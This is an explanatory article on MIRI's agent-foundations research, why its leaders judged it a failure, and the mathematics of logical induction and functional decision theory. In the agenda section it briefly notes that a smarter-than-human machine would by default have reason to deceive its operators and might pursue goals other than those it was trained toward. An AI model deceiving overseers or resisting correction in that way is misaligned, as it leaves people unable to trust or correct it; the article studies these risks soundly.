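# Why MIRI judged that its own alignment research had failed

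## What MIRI set out to do, and what it later called a failure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian nonprofit that studies how advanced artificial intelligence could go wrong and what might prevent it. From 2013 it mainly did research, much of it mathematical, into the theory that its staff thought a safe machine would need. In December 2020 its leaders lost hope in the project that had taken most of their effort since 2017, and within four years they had come to a similar view of the rest of the research. Both times, one of their complaints was that the work was going too slowly to be finished before someone built a dangerous machine.

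Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its official mission, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders wanted to do this quickly because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky had dropped that assumption by about 2003, and the priority shifted from speed to safety. For much of the following decade the institute ran conferences and built a community of people interested in making AI safe. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013, and that April it announced a turn from public outreach to mathematical research. Most of the judgments that MIRI's research had failed come from Yudkowsky and Nate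 Soares, who became executive director in 2015.

They were worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at or above human level. Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, and the way engineers now build AI makes this harder. A neural network is a very large collection of numbers that together turn an input into an output, and nobody chooses those numbers by hand. Engineers start with random numbers, measure how far the output is from what they wanted, and shift every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. This method, called gradient descent, can produce a system that works very well even though its makers cannot say how it works.

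Nate Soares, in MIRI's *2018 Update*, compared the danger to human evolution. Natural selection, like training, works by small improvements measured against one standard, the spread of an organism's genes. Yet it produced people who enjoy ice cream and use birth control. A network that engineers train towards one target might likewise pursue something else that only correlated with the target during training.

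### Why theory came first

MIRI set out its case for theory in December 2014, in a research agenda with six supporting papers that it announced in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The agenda, by Soares and Fallenstein (2014), was retitled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* in 2016. Agent foundations is research on the basic theory of agents that reason, choose and modify themselves.

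Soares and his co-author Benya Fallenstein began with the limits of testing. They cited a 2002 experiment that used an automated search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search produced a design that used the circuit board's tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features of the board that seemed relevant. A machine cleverer than its designers would find far more such solutions, in situations that no test had covered. By default it would also have reason to deceive its operators, since most goals are easier to reach with more resources and less interference.

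They therefore wanted a formal account, as well as good behaviour in tests, of what problem the system has to solve and why one should expect this particular system to solve it. Explaining why a particular system works must wait until the system exists, but people could start work in 2014 on the theoretical question of what problem it has to solve.

Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution: follow every move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then work backwards from the results. No computer can finish that search, but a programmer who understands it knows what a practical program should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for intelligence in general.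 They admitted that in many fields the application had come before the theory, and claimed only that some of the theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people.

They chose problems on which work could begin at once, which few others were studying, which bore on alignment more than on making AI powerful, and which it would be unsafe to leave to an AI. Six topics came out of this:

- Realistic world-models. The standard mathematics of a learning agent places it outside its environment, exchanging signals with it. What should replace this for an agent that is part of the world it studies?
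- Decision theory. What makes an action the best one available, if the agent is a deterministic program that will in fact take only one?
- Logical uncertainty. How should an agent reason about facts that follow from what it already knows but that it has not yet computed or proved?
- Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge. How can an agent trust a successor more intelligent than itself, whose actions it cannot work out in advance?
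- Error tolerance. What sort of reasoning would lead an agent to let its programmers correct it?
- Value specification. How can an agent learn what to value?

The topics from world-models to Vingean reflection concern an agent that would reliably pursue any goal, good or bad. They make up most of the agenda because Soares and Fallenstein saw the most questions there that researchers could already work on.

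### Deconfusion and the rocket

MIRI worked on these topics to achieve what it calls deconfusion, which Soares described as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He wrote that the point was not to learn directly from the solutions how to build an aligned AGI.

His example was infinity. At ten he was muddled about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and about what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of that equation. He thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less muddled. By twenty he understood infinity because others had since worked out coherent concepts that he had only to learn, not because he was a better mathematician than they were. In 2018 he thought that "optimization" and "aiming", as applied to AI, were still as muddled as the concept of infinity was in 1700. If asked what he meant by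 them, he would have had to be careful not to talk nonsense himself.

This is also how he wanted people to judge MIRI's results. Machine learning researchers did not use logical induction, MIRI's best-known result on logical uncertainty from its theorem-proving era, and he said they were not supposed to. It provided a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, when a few years earlier nobody could write one down.

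Yudkowsky put the same point as a story in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue from a world that has aeroplanes but neither calculus nor Newtonian mechanics. Beth, of the "Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute", worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not reach it. Alfonso, who thinks in terms of aircraft, expects the pilot to steer as needed. Beth's colleagues are studying how to fire an ideal cannonball, on a perfectly spherical Earth without air, so that it orbits for ever. Alfonso objects that nobody will fire a rocket out of a cannon. Beth agrees, but argues that anyone able to plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so she is alarmed that nobody can solve it.

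The story explains well why idealised mathematics can matter to engineers who will never apply it directly. It is weaker as evidence that MIRI had picked the right mathematics. Readers know that orbits and calculus do lead to the Moon, but Beth doesn't. She says that a stable orbit might teach her something fundamental, then adds, "Or maybe not!" MIRI also didn't know whether its mathematics would turn out to be useful.

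### Three research efforts

Agent Foundations, which began with MIRI's turn to mathematics in 2013, was its longest-running research effort. From 2018, MIRI presented much of this work as embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about and smaller than it.

In July 2016 MIRI announced in *New paper* (2016) that it would spend about half its research time on a new machine learning agenda and half on its old one. Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch had drawn up eight problems to study in case advanced AI came fairly soon and developed fairly directly from existing methods. In *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, an online discussion, a MIRI staff member called this scenario relatively pessimistic because it left little time for alignment research and assumed systems not much more principled than the deep learning of the day.

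The problems were closer to engineering than those of 2014. Suppose a cooking robot finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether to cook the cat. It might detect that its training examples don't make clear whether cats count as food, and ask a person. Or it might use a cautious concept of food that excludes every doubtful case. Other problems were how to penalise large side effects and how to make a system stop once it had done a task well enough.

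Taylor and LaVictoire had left by the following summer, according to MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017). MIRI cut the work back that year. *2017 in Review* (2018) explained that MIRI still thought the problems highly important but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other agendas. This effort had started from the kind of AI that companies went on to build, and MIRI pursued it for less time than any of its others.

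By then MIRI had turned to a third project. *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that senior staff had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive early, partly because the Go program AlphaGo had beaten the best human players without any great conceptual advance. That year MIRI began a mostly undisclosed, engineering-heavy programme to find a basis for AI other than gradient descent. The aim was still deconfusion, but programmers could now help, whereas Agent Foundations had needed what Soares called a "relatively atypical" breed of mathematician.

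### Who judged which effort

Early in 2017 Soares rated each area of MIRI's public research from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress), based on its largest technical result. In the published ratings, logical uncertainty and the problem of learning about a world one is part of, which were rated together, got a 5 for both 2015 and 2016. Decision theory got a 3 for both years, and Vingean reflection rose from 3 to 4. Error tolerance got a 1 both times, though Soares had predicted a 3 each year, and value specification rose from 1 to 2. MIRI was rating its own work, so the ratings deserve some suspicion, although several are low. By these ratings, progress was greatest in the theory of reasoning and smallest in error tolerance and value specification, the areas closest to keeping a machine correctable and giving it good aims.

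The word "failed" came later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), where Soares wrote that a different programme, the one from 2017, had "largely failed". Nine days later, MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) used the milder phrase "less concrete progress than we expected".

Some readers thought this meant the end of MIRI's work on agent foundations. One of them started a thread on the forum LessWrong, *What are some alternative approaches to agent foundations*, believing that MIRI had given up its main approach to the subject. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that it was scaling back the directions it had begun in 2017, and that work on agent foundations and embedded agency continued. The poster then changed the wording and explained that he had meant any research into how agency works, not the 2014 agenda in particular. The mistake was understandable, because Soares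 himself had described the 2017 programme as a way to tackle the same sort of problem from new angles.

| Date | Who judged | Which effort | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | MIRI | Agent Foundations | "substantial progress" |
| November 2018 | MIRI | 2016 machine-learning agenda | "less obviously tractable" than the others |
| November 2018 | MIRI | Embedded agency and the 2017 programme | "very excited" |
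| December 2019 | MIRI, as MIRI recalled a year later | 2017 programme | "steady progress", but disappointing concrete results |
| 21 December 2020 | Soares, writing for MIRI | 2017 programme | "largely failed" |
| 30 December 2020 | MIRI | 2017 programme | "less concrete progress than we expected" |
| 2022 | Bensinger, reporting the views of Soares and Yudkowsky | All of MIRI's research, past and current | Too slow for their timelines |
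| 2024 | MIRI | Agent Foundations | Too slow; MIRI parted with the team |

In the entry for 2022, "timelines" are estimates of how long until AGI exists. Bensinger warned that neither man had checked his account of their views.

### Three meanings of "failed"

Agent Foundations produced logical induction, a family of decision theories and the first clear statements of several problems, including corrigibility, so it did not fail by producing nothing. Bensinger said in 2022 that the work had produced useful results and was still doing so. Outsiders can say much less about the 2017 programme because MIRI published so little of it.

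The most consistent charge from MIRI's leaders was that the programme's results, even if good, would come too late. That judgement depends on the results and on estimates of how much work and time remain. If the estimate of time shortens, theorems that had counted as good progress could come to seem hopelessly slow. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein wrote that their problems would be worth solving whether smarter-than-human machines came in ten years or a hundred. By early 2017 MIRI's researchers thought AGI by 2035 more likely than they had a year or two before, though they still gave a medium-to-high probability to its not arriving by then.

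Finally, the results might not help even if someone completed them. The theory could be wrong about its subject, or correct but useless for the systems people actually build. MIRI did not conclude this about Agent Foundations, but Soares recognized in 2018 that a short deadline could lead to this outcome. If deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, he wrote, most of the value of MIRI's work would have to come from applying it directly to deep-learning systems. MIRI also could not easily find out in advance whether the work would apply. Soares acknowledged that the evidence of deconfusion was, for the moment, mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible.

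## Logical induction: probabilities for mathematical claims

In September 2016 MIRI published logical induction, a partial solution to logical uncertainty. The method assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and improves them over time.

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, introduced the problem to readers of a mathematics blog by asking them to quickly give the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. Nobody can work that out in time, so it seems sensible to give each of the ten digits a one in ten chance. But the definition of pi determines the digit, so under the ordinary rules of probability, someone who accepts that definition cannot be 10% sure that the digit is a 7.

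One of those rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "the digit is a 7" is a theorem, and since every statement implies a theorem, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that a perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is anything else, the reasoner must give "the digit is a 7" a probability of zero. Ordinary probability theory thus describes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, a difficulty the statistician I. J. Good had noticed by 1950.

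Probability theory works well when you are uncertain because you lack evidence, but not when you are uncertain because you haven't finished reasoning. Suppose you know a computer's program and want to predict its output. If the input was decided by a coin toss you didn't see, thinking won't reveal how the coin landed, but you can use Bayes' theorem to learn from any evidence you find. If you know the input too, you are unsure only because you haven't worked through the program. Thinking should then change your mind without new evidence, and Bayes' theorem doesn't cover that kind of change. An AI that reasons about computer programs, including its own, would often be in this second position.

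Several philosophers and computer scientists had proposed applying the rule about implication only after somebody has proved the implication. That removes the contradiction, but it doesn't determine what the probability should be before then.

### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues divide time into days. A slow "deductive process" adds theorems to a list each day. On day *n*, for example, the list might contain everything that has a proof of at most *n* characters from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Each day the reasoner gives every sentence of arithmetic a number between 0 and 1, and it should do better than waiting for the list.

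"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. The reasoner has to buy and sell shares at its own prices.

The other parties are traders, which are programs that each day produce a strategy for turning the prices up to and including that day's into orders to buy or sell. A trader must be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to produce the strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its orders must also change smoothly as the prices change.

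If a share in the sentence "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is even" costs 50 cents and a share in its negation costs 45 cents, a trader can buy one of each for 95 cents. One of the two sentences must be true, so the pair is worth a dollar, and the trader gains 5 cents without knowing anything about pi. A single gain like this is harmless to the market. But if the two prices keep adding up to 95 cents, the trader can buy another pair every day. It will have gained 50 dollars after a thousand days, and its gains will keep growing without limit, at no risk.

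Garrabrant and colleagues say that such a trader exploits the market. In general, they have to value shares whose sentences are still undecided, so they look at every way of calling sentences true or false that does not yet conflict, by elementary logic, with the theorems on the list. They call each of these a plausible world. If *T*ᵢ is what the trader buys and sells on day *i*, and *W*(…) is the value of a set of holdings in world *W*, they consider all the numbers

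*W*(*T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₙ)

for every day *n* and every world *W* still plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if these numbers never fall below some fixed loss but rise above every limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

Exploitation requires a limit on losses. Someone who buys 10 shares and sells them at a profit, then does the same with 100 and then 1,000, might win every time, but this does not count as exploitation because the possible loss keeps growing.

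The idea comes from an older defence of probability theory. In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti argued that rational beliefs are those that no bookmaker can exploit with a set of bets guaranteed to lose you money. No reasoner with limited computing power can meet that standard, because the bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the standard by requiring the bookmaker to be an efficient program and allowing the reasoner to lose money, as long as the losses don't grow without limit.

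### How the algorithm sets the prices

The main theorem of *Logical Induction* is that, for any deductive process, some program satisfies this criterion. This isn't obvious, since the market has to withstand infinitely many efficient traders. The proof builds the program in three steps.

First, it puts each trader on a budget. It can list every efficient trader by going through all pairs of a computer program and a time limit. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could take a copy past its budget in some plausible world.

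Next, it merges the copies into one large trader, the "trading firm". The copy of trader number *k* with a budget of *b* dollars gets the weight 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, so traders further down the list count for less. On day *n* only the first *n* traders take part, which keeps the calculation finite. With these weights, the firm can never lose more than two dollars. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, because a tiny fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited.

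Finally, the program looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because of a rule that raises the price of each sentence the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of each one it wants to sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. The firm's orders change smoothly with the prices, so the adjusted prices do too, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only sentences that cost a full dollar and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it cannot profit in any world. The program tries one list of prices after another until it finds one that limits the firm's gain on day *n* to 1/2ⁿ dollars. Over all days, these limits add up to no more than one dollar, so the firm does not exploit the market, and neither does any trader in the firm.

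The need for smooth orders is clearest with a sentence about its own price, such as "on day *n* this sentence costs less than 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy it; otherwise it is false and they should sell. No price would be stable against a trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, but a trader that switches gradually must pass through some price at which it does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices for a series of such sentences approach 50 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side of 50 cents they fall on. The method thereby avoids a paradox that would otherwise defeat any system with accurate beliefs about itself.

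### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed the algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more followed. This is the best evidence that the criterion captures something about good reasoning, since they did not build in those ten separately. Most of the proofs show that if the prices lacked a property, some trader could get rich by exploiting this.

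Convergence is the simplest case. Suppose the price of a sentence kept swinging below 40 cents and above 60 cents forever. A trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. No trader can make unlimited profits this way against a logical inductor, so every price must settle. In the limit, the prices also obey the laws of probability, with theorems at 1 and contradictions at 0. Sentences that the axioms can neither prove nor refute end up strictly between 0 and 1.

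An earlier algorithm by Abram Demski, later a MIRI researcher, was already consistent in the limit. Pricing every claim at zero and correcting each theorem's price when its proof appears would also get every theorem right eventually. Logical induction added the ability to assign high probabilities to some theorems long before they are proved. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. One can still prove it for any particular input by running the program. The claims "on input *n* the output is 0, 1 or 2" are quick to write down, however long they take to check. If the market kept underpricing them, a trader could keep buying them and profit when the proofs arrived. So the price of the *n*th claim gets close to a dollar by day *n*, even if the proof will take millions of days longer. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician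 G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

A matching result applies to digits of pi at positions that grow so fast that nobody can compute the digits in time. If no efficient method of picking among these digits does better than chance, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents further along the series. The criterion therefore requires the common-sense answer to Yuan's question for such a series, although the theorem doesn't constrain the price of one particular digit on one particular day.

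Logical inductors are also calibrated in a limited sense. Among the claims in a series that they give a probability of about 80%, the proportion that proves true will approach about 80% if it settles at all. But it may never settle. Suppose claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and in each block a single unpredictable digit of pi makes all the claims true or all of them false. The reasoner is right to give each claim a probability of 50%, but after a block of a billion true claims, at least 90% of the claims so far will have been true.

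The last main property is self-trust. Roughly, the inductor's probability for a claim, given that it will later put that claim above 95%, is at least 95%, even if the claim's current price is low. Kurt Gödel and later logicians showed that systems which reason only by proof cannot have strong forms of trust in their own proofs. Logical inductors have a weaker, probabilistic kind. This matters for tiling, an agent's ability to approve successors that share its goals and way of reasoning, because an agent that could not trust its own later conclusions would have little reason to trust a successor's.

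A logical inductor working from Peano's axioms also comes to assign a high probability to there being no proof of a contradiction within any length that a program can specify. It never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent, which the axioms themselves cannot prove.

### What it leaves out

These guarantees are weaker than they may sound, because the criterion concerns only long-run behavior and allows prices to be badly wrong on any finite number of days. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if you set all its prices to zero on the 23rd day.

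There is also no general way to calculate how long the long run is. No program can calculate, for every theorem, the day after which its price will stay above 99 cents, 99.9 cents and so on, because such a program could be used to decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which is impossible. This limit applies to every logical inductor.

The particular algorithm is also very slow, since it searches through lists of prices by brute force for an ever-growing number of traders. MIRI called it "computable (though inefficient)" when announcing the paper. "Logical Induction" itself describes the running time as "abysmal" and says logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". Garrabrant and colleagues compared their work with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. Solomonoff's ideal predictor weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. No computer can run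 it, but its basic idea of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in machine learning.

For MIRI's purposes, the most serious gap was that logical induction is not a theory of action. A logical inductor works through everything and has no way of choosing what to work on, so it cannot be directed to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture when a decision depends on it. Logical induction also left open the 2014 agenda's puzzle about deterministic agents. To choose well, such an agent has to consider what would happen if it took an action that it will not take, and that supposition contradicts a mathematical fact about its own program. People handle some contradictory suppositions without trouble. In 1993 a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, a certain unusual kind of elliptic curve would exist. The theorem was proved the next year, and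 by the rules of logic anything now follows from its denial. A logical inductor might give sensible answers to such questions before a proof is found, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not prove that it would.

One of the seventeen properties on their list is that a reasoner should grow certain of a general law as it sees more and more of the law's instances confirmed. Mathematicians had already shown that no computable method can combine this property with consistency in the limit, so no method of this kind can have it.

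### MIRI's own estimate

MIRI reportedly took almost six months to decide whether to release the result. Anna Salamon, a member of its board, recalled in MIRI's 2018 update that it had "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction was not dangerous, even though the work contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. MIRI worried that an advance in understanding might also help people build more powerful AI, a concern that later led it to keep most of its research private. The algorithm itself does not seem to justify such a long delay, since nobody could run it on a problem of any size, and the case for caution rested on what other people might do with the ideas.

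MIRI's *October 2016 Newsletter* called the logical induction paper "our big announcement". It also reported a one-year grant of $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. Outside observers later recalled that Open Philanthropy had thought poorly of MIRI's earlier research, and that it made a further, substantial donation because it liked the paper.

In 2018, Nate Soares wrote that logical inductors give "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" when they talk about mathematics, but not a full answer to how such reasoning works. He thought the clue mattered because a real AI might well reason about mathematics in the same way. He was excited that he and his colleagues understood a little more than before, not about any particular theorem or algorithm in the paper, and he credited writing the paper with part of that progress.

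The 2016 paper, which Soares co-wrote, had been somewhat more ambitious. It suggested that logical inductors could already replace the all-knowing reasoners in the formal models of economics and game theory. It also expressed hope that the method would eventually lead to useful algorithms, and it sketched an experiment in which researchers would choose a narrow subject, gather some fast and simple traders, use gradient descent to find nearly stable prices, and see whether the system picked up logical patterns. Logical induction had succeeded as deconfusion as soon as it was written down, but the engineering had barely begun, so MIRI could count it as a real achievement while still thinking that alignment was a long way off.

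### Later work

The first extensions came within weeks. In October, MIRI (2016) listed research notes including *Universal Inductors*, *Logical Inductors That Trust Their Limits* and a proof that the set of logical inductors is not convex, which means that averaging two logical inductors does not always give another. The following year, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) presented the criterion again in a shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*.

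The result changed how some researchers at MIRI thought about rational belief. MIRI (2020) listed Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* among the year's highlights. Demski granted that one could read the essay as merely an explanation of logical induction, but he thought it pointed to an important shift in perspective. The same list included infra-Bayesianism, a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong about the world. MIRI hoped the framework would help combine learning from experience with logical deduction, which is close to what logical induction had set out to do. It also hoped to apply the framework to decision theory, where logical induction had little to offer.

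Logical induction was still part of the theoretical literature in 2026. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on the subject, presents logical induction as one answer to a problem about cooperation between programs. Some programs will cooperate with another program only if they can prove, within a fixed limit on computation, that it will cooperate too. Such a program cannot act on a claim that is merely likely. Logical induction supplies probabilities for such claims. In November, *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cited the 2016 paper in a study of Solomonoff's predictor, alongside Kosoy's 2017 work on forecasting with incomplete models.

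## Decision theory: how an agent should choose when others can predict it

Logical induction is a way of forming beliefs, and MIRI also wanted a theory of how an agent should act on them. Decision theorists mostly agree that, in outline, the agent should imagine taking each available action, work out how good the results would be on average, and take the action with the highest average. They disagree about what else should change in the imagined world along with the action. The disagreement matters mainly when somebody has predicted the choice in advance.

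An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) treats its action as evidence about the world and picks the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) considers only what its action would cause. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a third option, functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. When it imagines a different output, it also imagines that anyone else who worked out the same function, perhaps to predict the agent, got that output too.

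Each theory tells the agent to choose the action *a* that makes a certain average as large as possible. With *V* for the value of the outcome and *E* for the average, these are:

- EDT: *E*(*V* | action = *a*), the average value given the news that the action is *a*.
- CDT: *E*(*V* | do(action = *a*)), where "do" means changing the action and everything it causes, and leaving the rest of the world alone.
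- FDT: *E*(*V* | do(output of my decision function = *a*)), which applies the same operation to the computation behind the action.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put in the million if she expected you to take only the opaque box and otherwise left it empty, and she has now gone away.

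| Theory | Value of taking the opaque box only | Value of taking both | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 | 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 | Opaque box only |
| CDT | *p* × $1,000,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Both |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | Opaque box only |

Here *p* is the probability that the opaque box is already full. The CDT agent's choice cannot change *p*, so taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better. But the predictor can follow this reasoning too, so CDT agents usually find the opaque box empty and leave with $1,000.

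Many philosophers accept this result and say that the predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she rewards people who predictably take one box, however they reach that decision, and that anybody can do this.

The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy has the same structure. You and your copy sit in separate rooms, and each of you must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. A CDT agent defects, because its choice can't affect the copy's and defecting pays $1,000 more either way. The copy reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. An FDT agent reasons that it and its copy are following the same reasoning, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. It therefore cooperates, and each gets $1,000,000.

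An EDT agent would cooperate too. To show why they wanted a new theory, Yudkowsky and Soares used a blackmail case from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), an earlier MIRI paper by Soares and Fallenstein. You hear a rumor that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. Then you get a letter from an honest and perfect predictor who knows whether the rumor is true. She sent it only because either you have no termites and will pay her $1,000, or you have termites and won't pay. An EDT agent pays, because paying would show that the house has no termites. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites, so anyone who can predict an EDT agent can keep taking its money. CDT and FDT agents refuse to pay.

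In other cases, FDT does better than both CDT and EDT. In one, a driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to the city if you promise to pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a CDT agent has nothing to gain by paying, and for an EDT agent, paying is only evidence that it will be $1,000 poorer. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves them behind. An FDT agent would pay, so it can make the promise honestly and gets the ride.

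*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) takes its title from a story about a man who meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had expected to find him. Suppose Death predicts perfectly and fleeing costs $1,000. A CDT agent that expects to stay concludes that it should flee, but once it expects to flee, it concludes that it should stay. Yudkowsky and Soares add that such an agent would refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin that Death cannot predict, even though tossing it would give a 50% chance of survival. The agent treats Death's location as independent of its choice, so it acts as if it already had at least that chance. An FDT agent recognizes that Death will be wherever it goes, so it stays and saves the $1,000.

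When MIRI announced the first version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* in March 2017, it said that FDT gained more utility than all earlier theories in every case the paper considered. *The Journal of Philosophy* published the paper three years later. A philosophy journal rejected the longer paper, *Functional Decision Theory*, after a round of revisions.

### Programs that read each other's code

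MIRI's most solid result in this area is older than FDT and doesn't depend on it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that play the game once, after reading each other's source code.

Economists had already noticed that a program could cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everyone else. No opponent can take advantage of such a program, but adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make the two defect against each other. A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it will do. But if the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another simulation, and neither program ever finishes.

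Barasz and colleagues' solution was a program they called FairBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Two FairBots might seem equally likely to end up cooperating or defecting, since each is waiting for evidence about the other. In fact they always cooperate:

1. Suppose there were a proof that both cooperate.
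2. Each FairBot would find it and so cooperate, which would make the proved statement true.
3. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then one can prove the statement itself.
4. So there is a proof that both cooperate. Each program finds it, and they cooperate.

This works even if different people wrote the two FairBots in different programming languages. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its axioms can't be used to prove anything false. But it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could safely defect. A second program, PrudentBot, fixes this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

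These programs can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proved a version for programs with limited computation. Researchers still use the idea. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) rederives FairBot's cooperation for a study of programs that base their actions on each other's code.

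But FairBot follows a rule written for one game. A general-purpose agent would have to compare the consequences of cooperating and defecting and choose the better option, which FairBot doesn't do. Barasz and colleagues also tried to define what would make one of these programs the best possible, and found several obstacles to any useful definition.

### What if a computation had a different output?

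An agent that does compare consequences runs into the main gap in FDT. A fixed function has only one output for a given input. If an FDT agent's function returns "take one", then asking what would happen if it returned "take both boxes" means supposing something mathematically impossible, like 6,288 + 1,048 not being 7,336. There is no accepted account of what would follow from such a supposition. MIRI's researchers called such an account a theory of logical counterfactuals.

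In Newcomb's problem, it seems obvious that the predictor's forecast should change with the function's output, while the laws of arithmetic and the price of bread should not. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula needs a diagram of which facts depend on that output, and they assume that the agent already has it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had worked out how to infer a diagram of causes from observation and experiment, but there was no such method for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares called finding one "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. They considered the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", because people manage to think about unproved mathematical claims and about what others expect of them.

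*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) showed that the problem can arise without a predictor. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that knows its own source code can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. With enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5, even though this procedure looks foolproof.

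The trouble comes from the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the agent could prove this statement, it would take the $5, which makes the first half true. The second half would also be true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic any "if" statement about something that doesn't happen counts as true. The agent can prove that the statement would be true if it were provable, and Löb's theorem, which also lets two FairBots cooperate, then guarantees a proof of the statement itself. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5 instead of the $10, and more thinking doesn't prevent the mistake.

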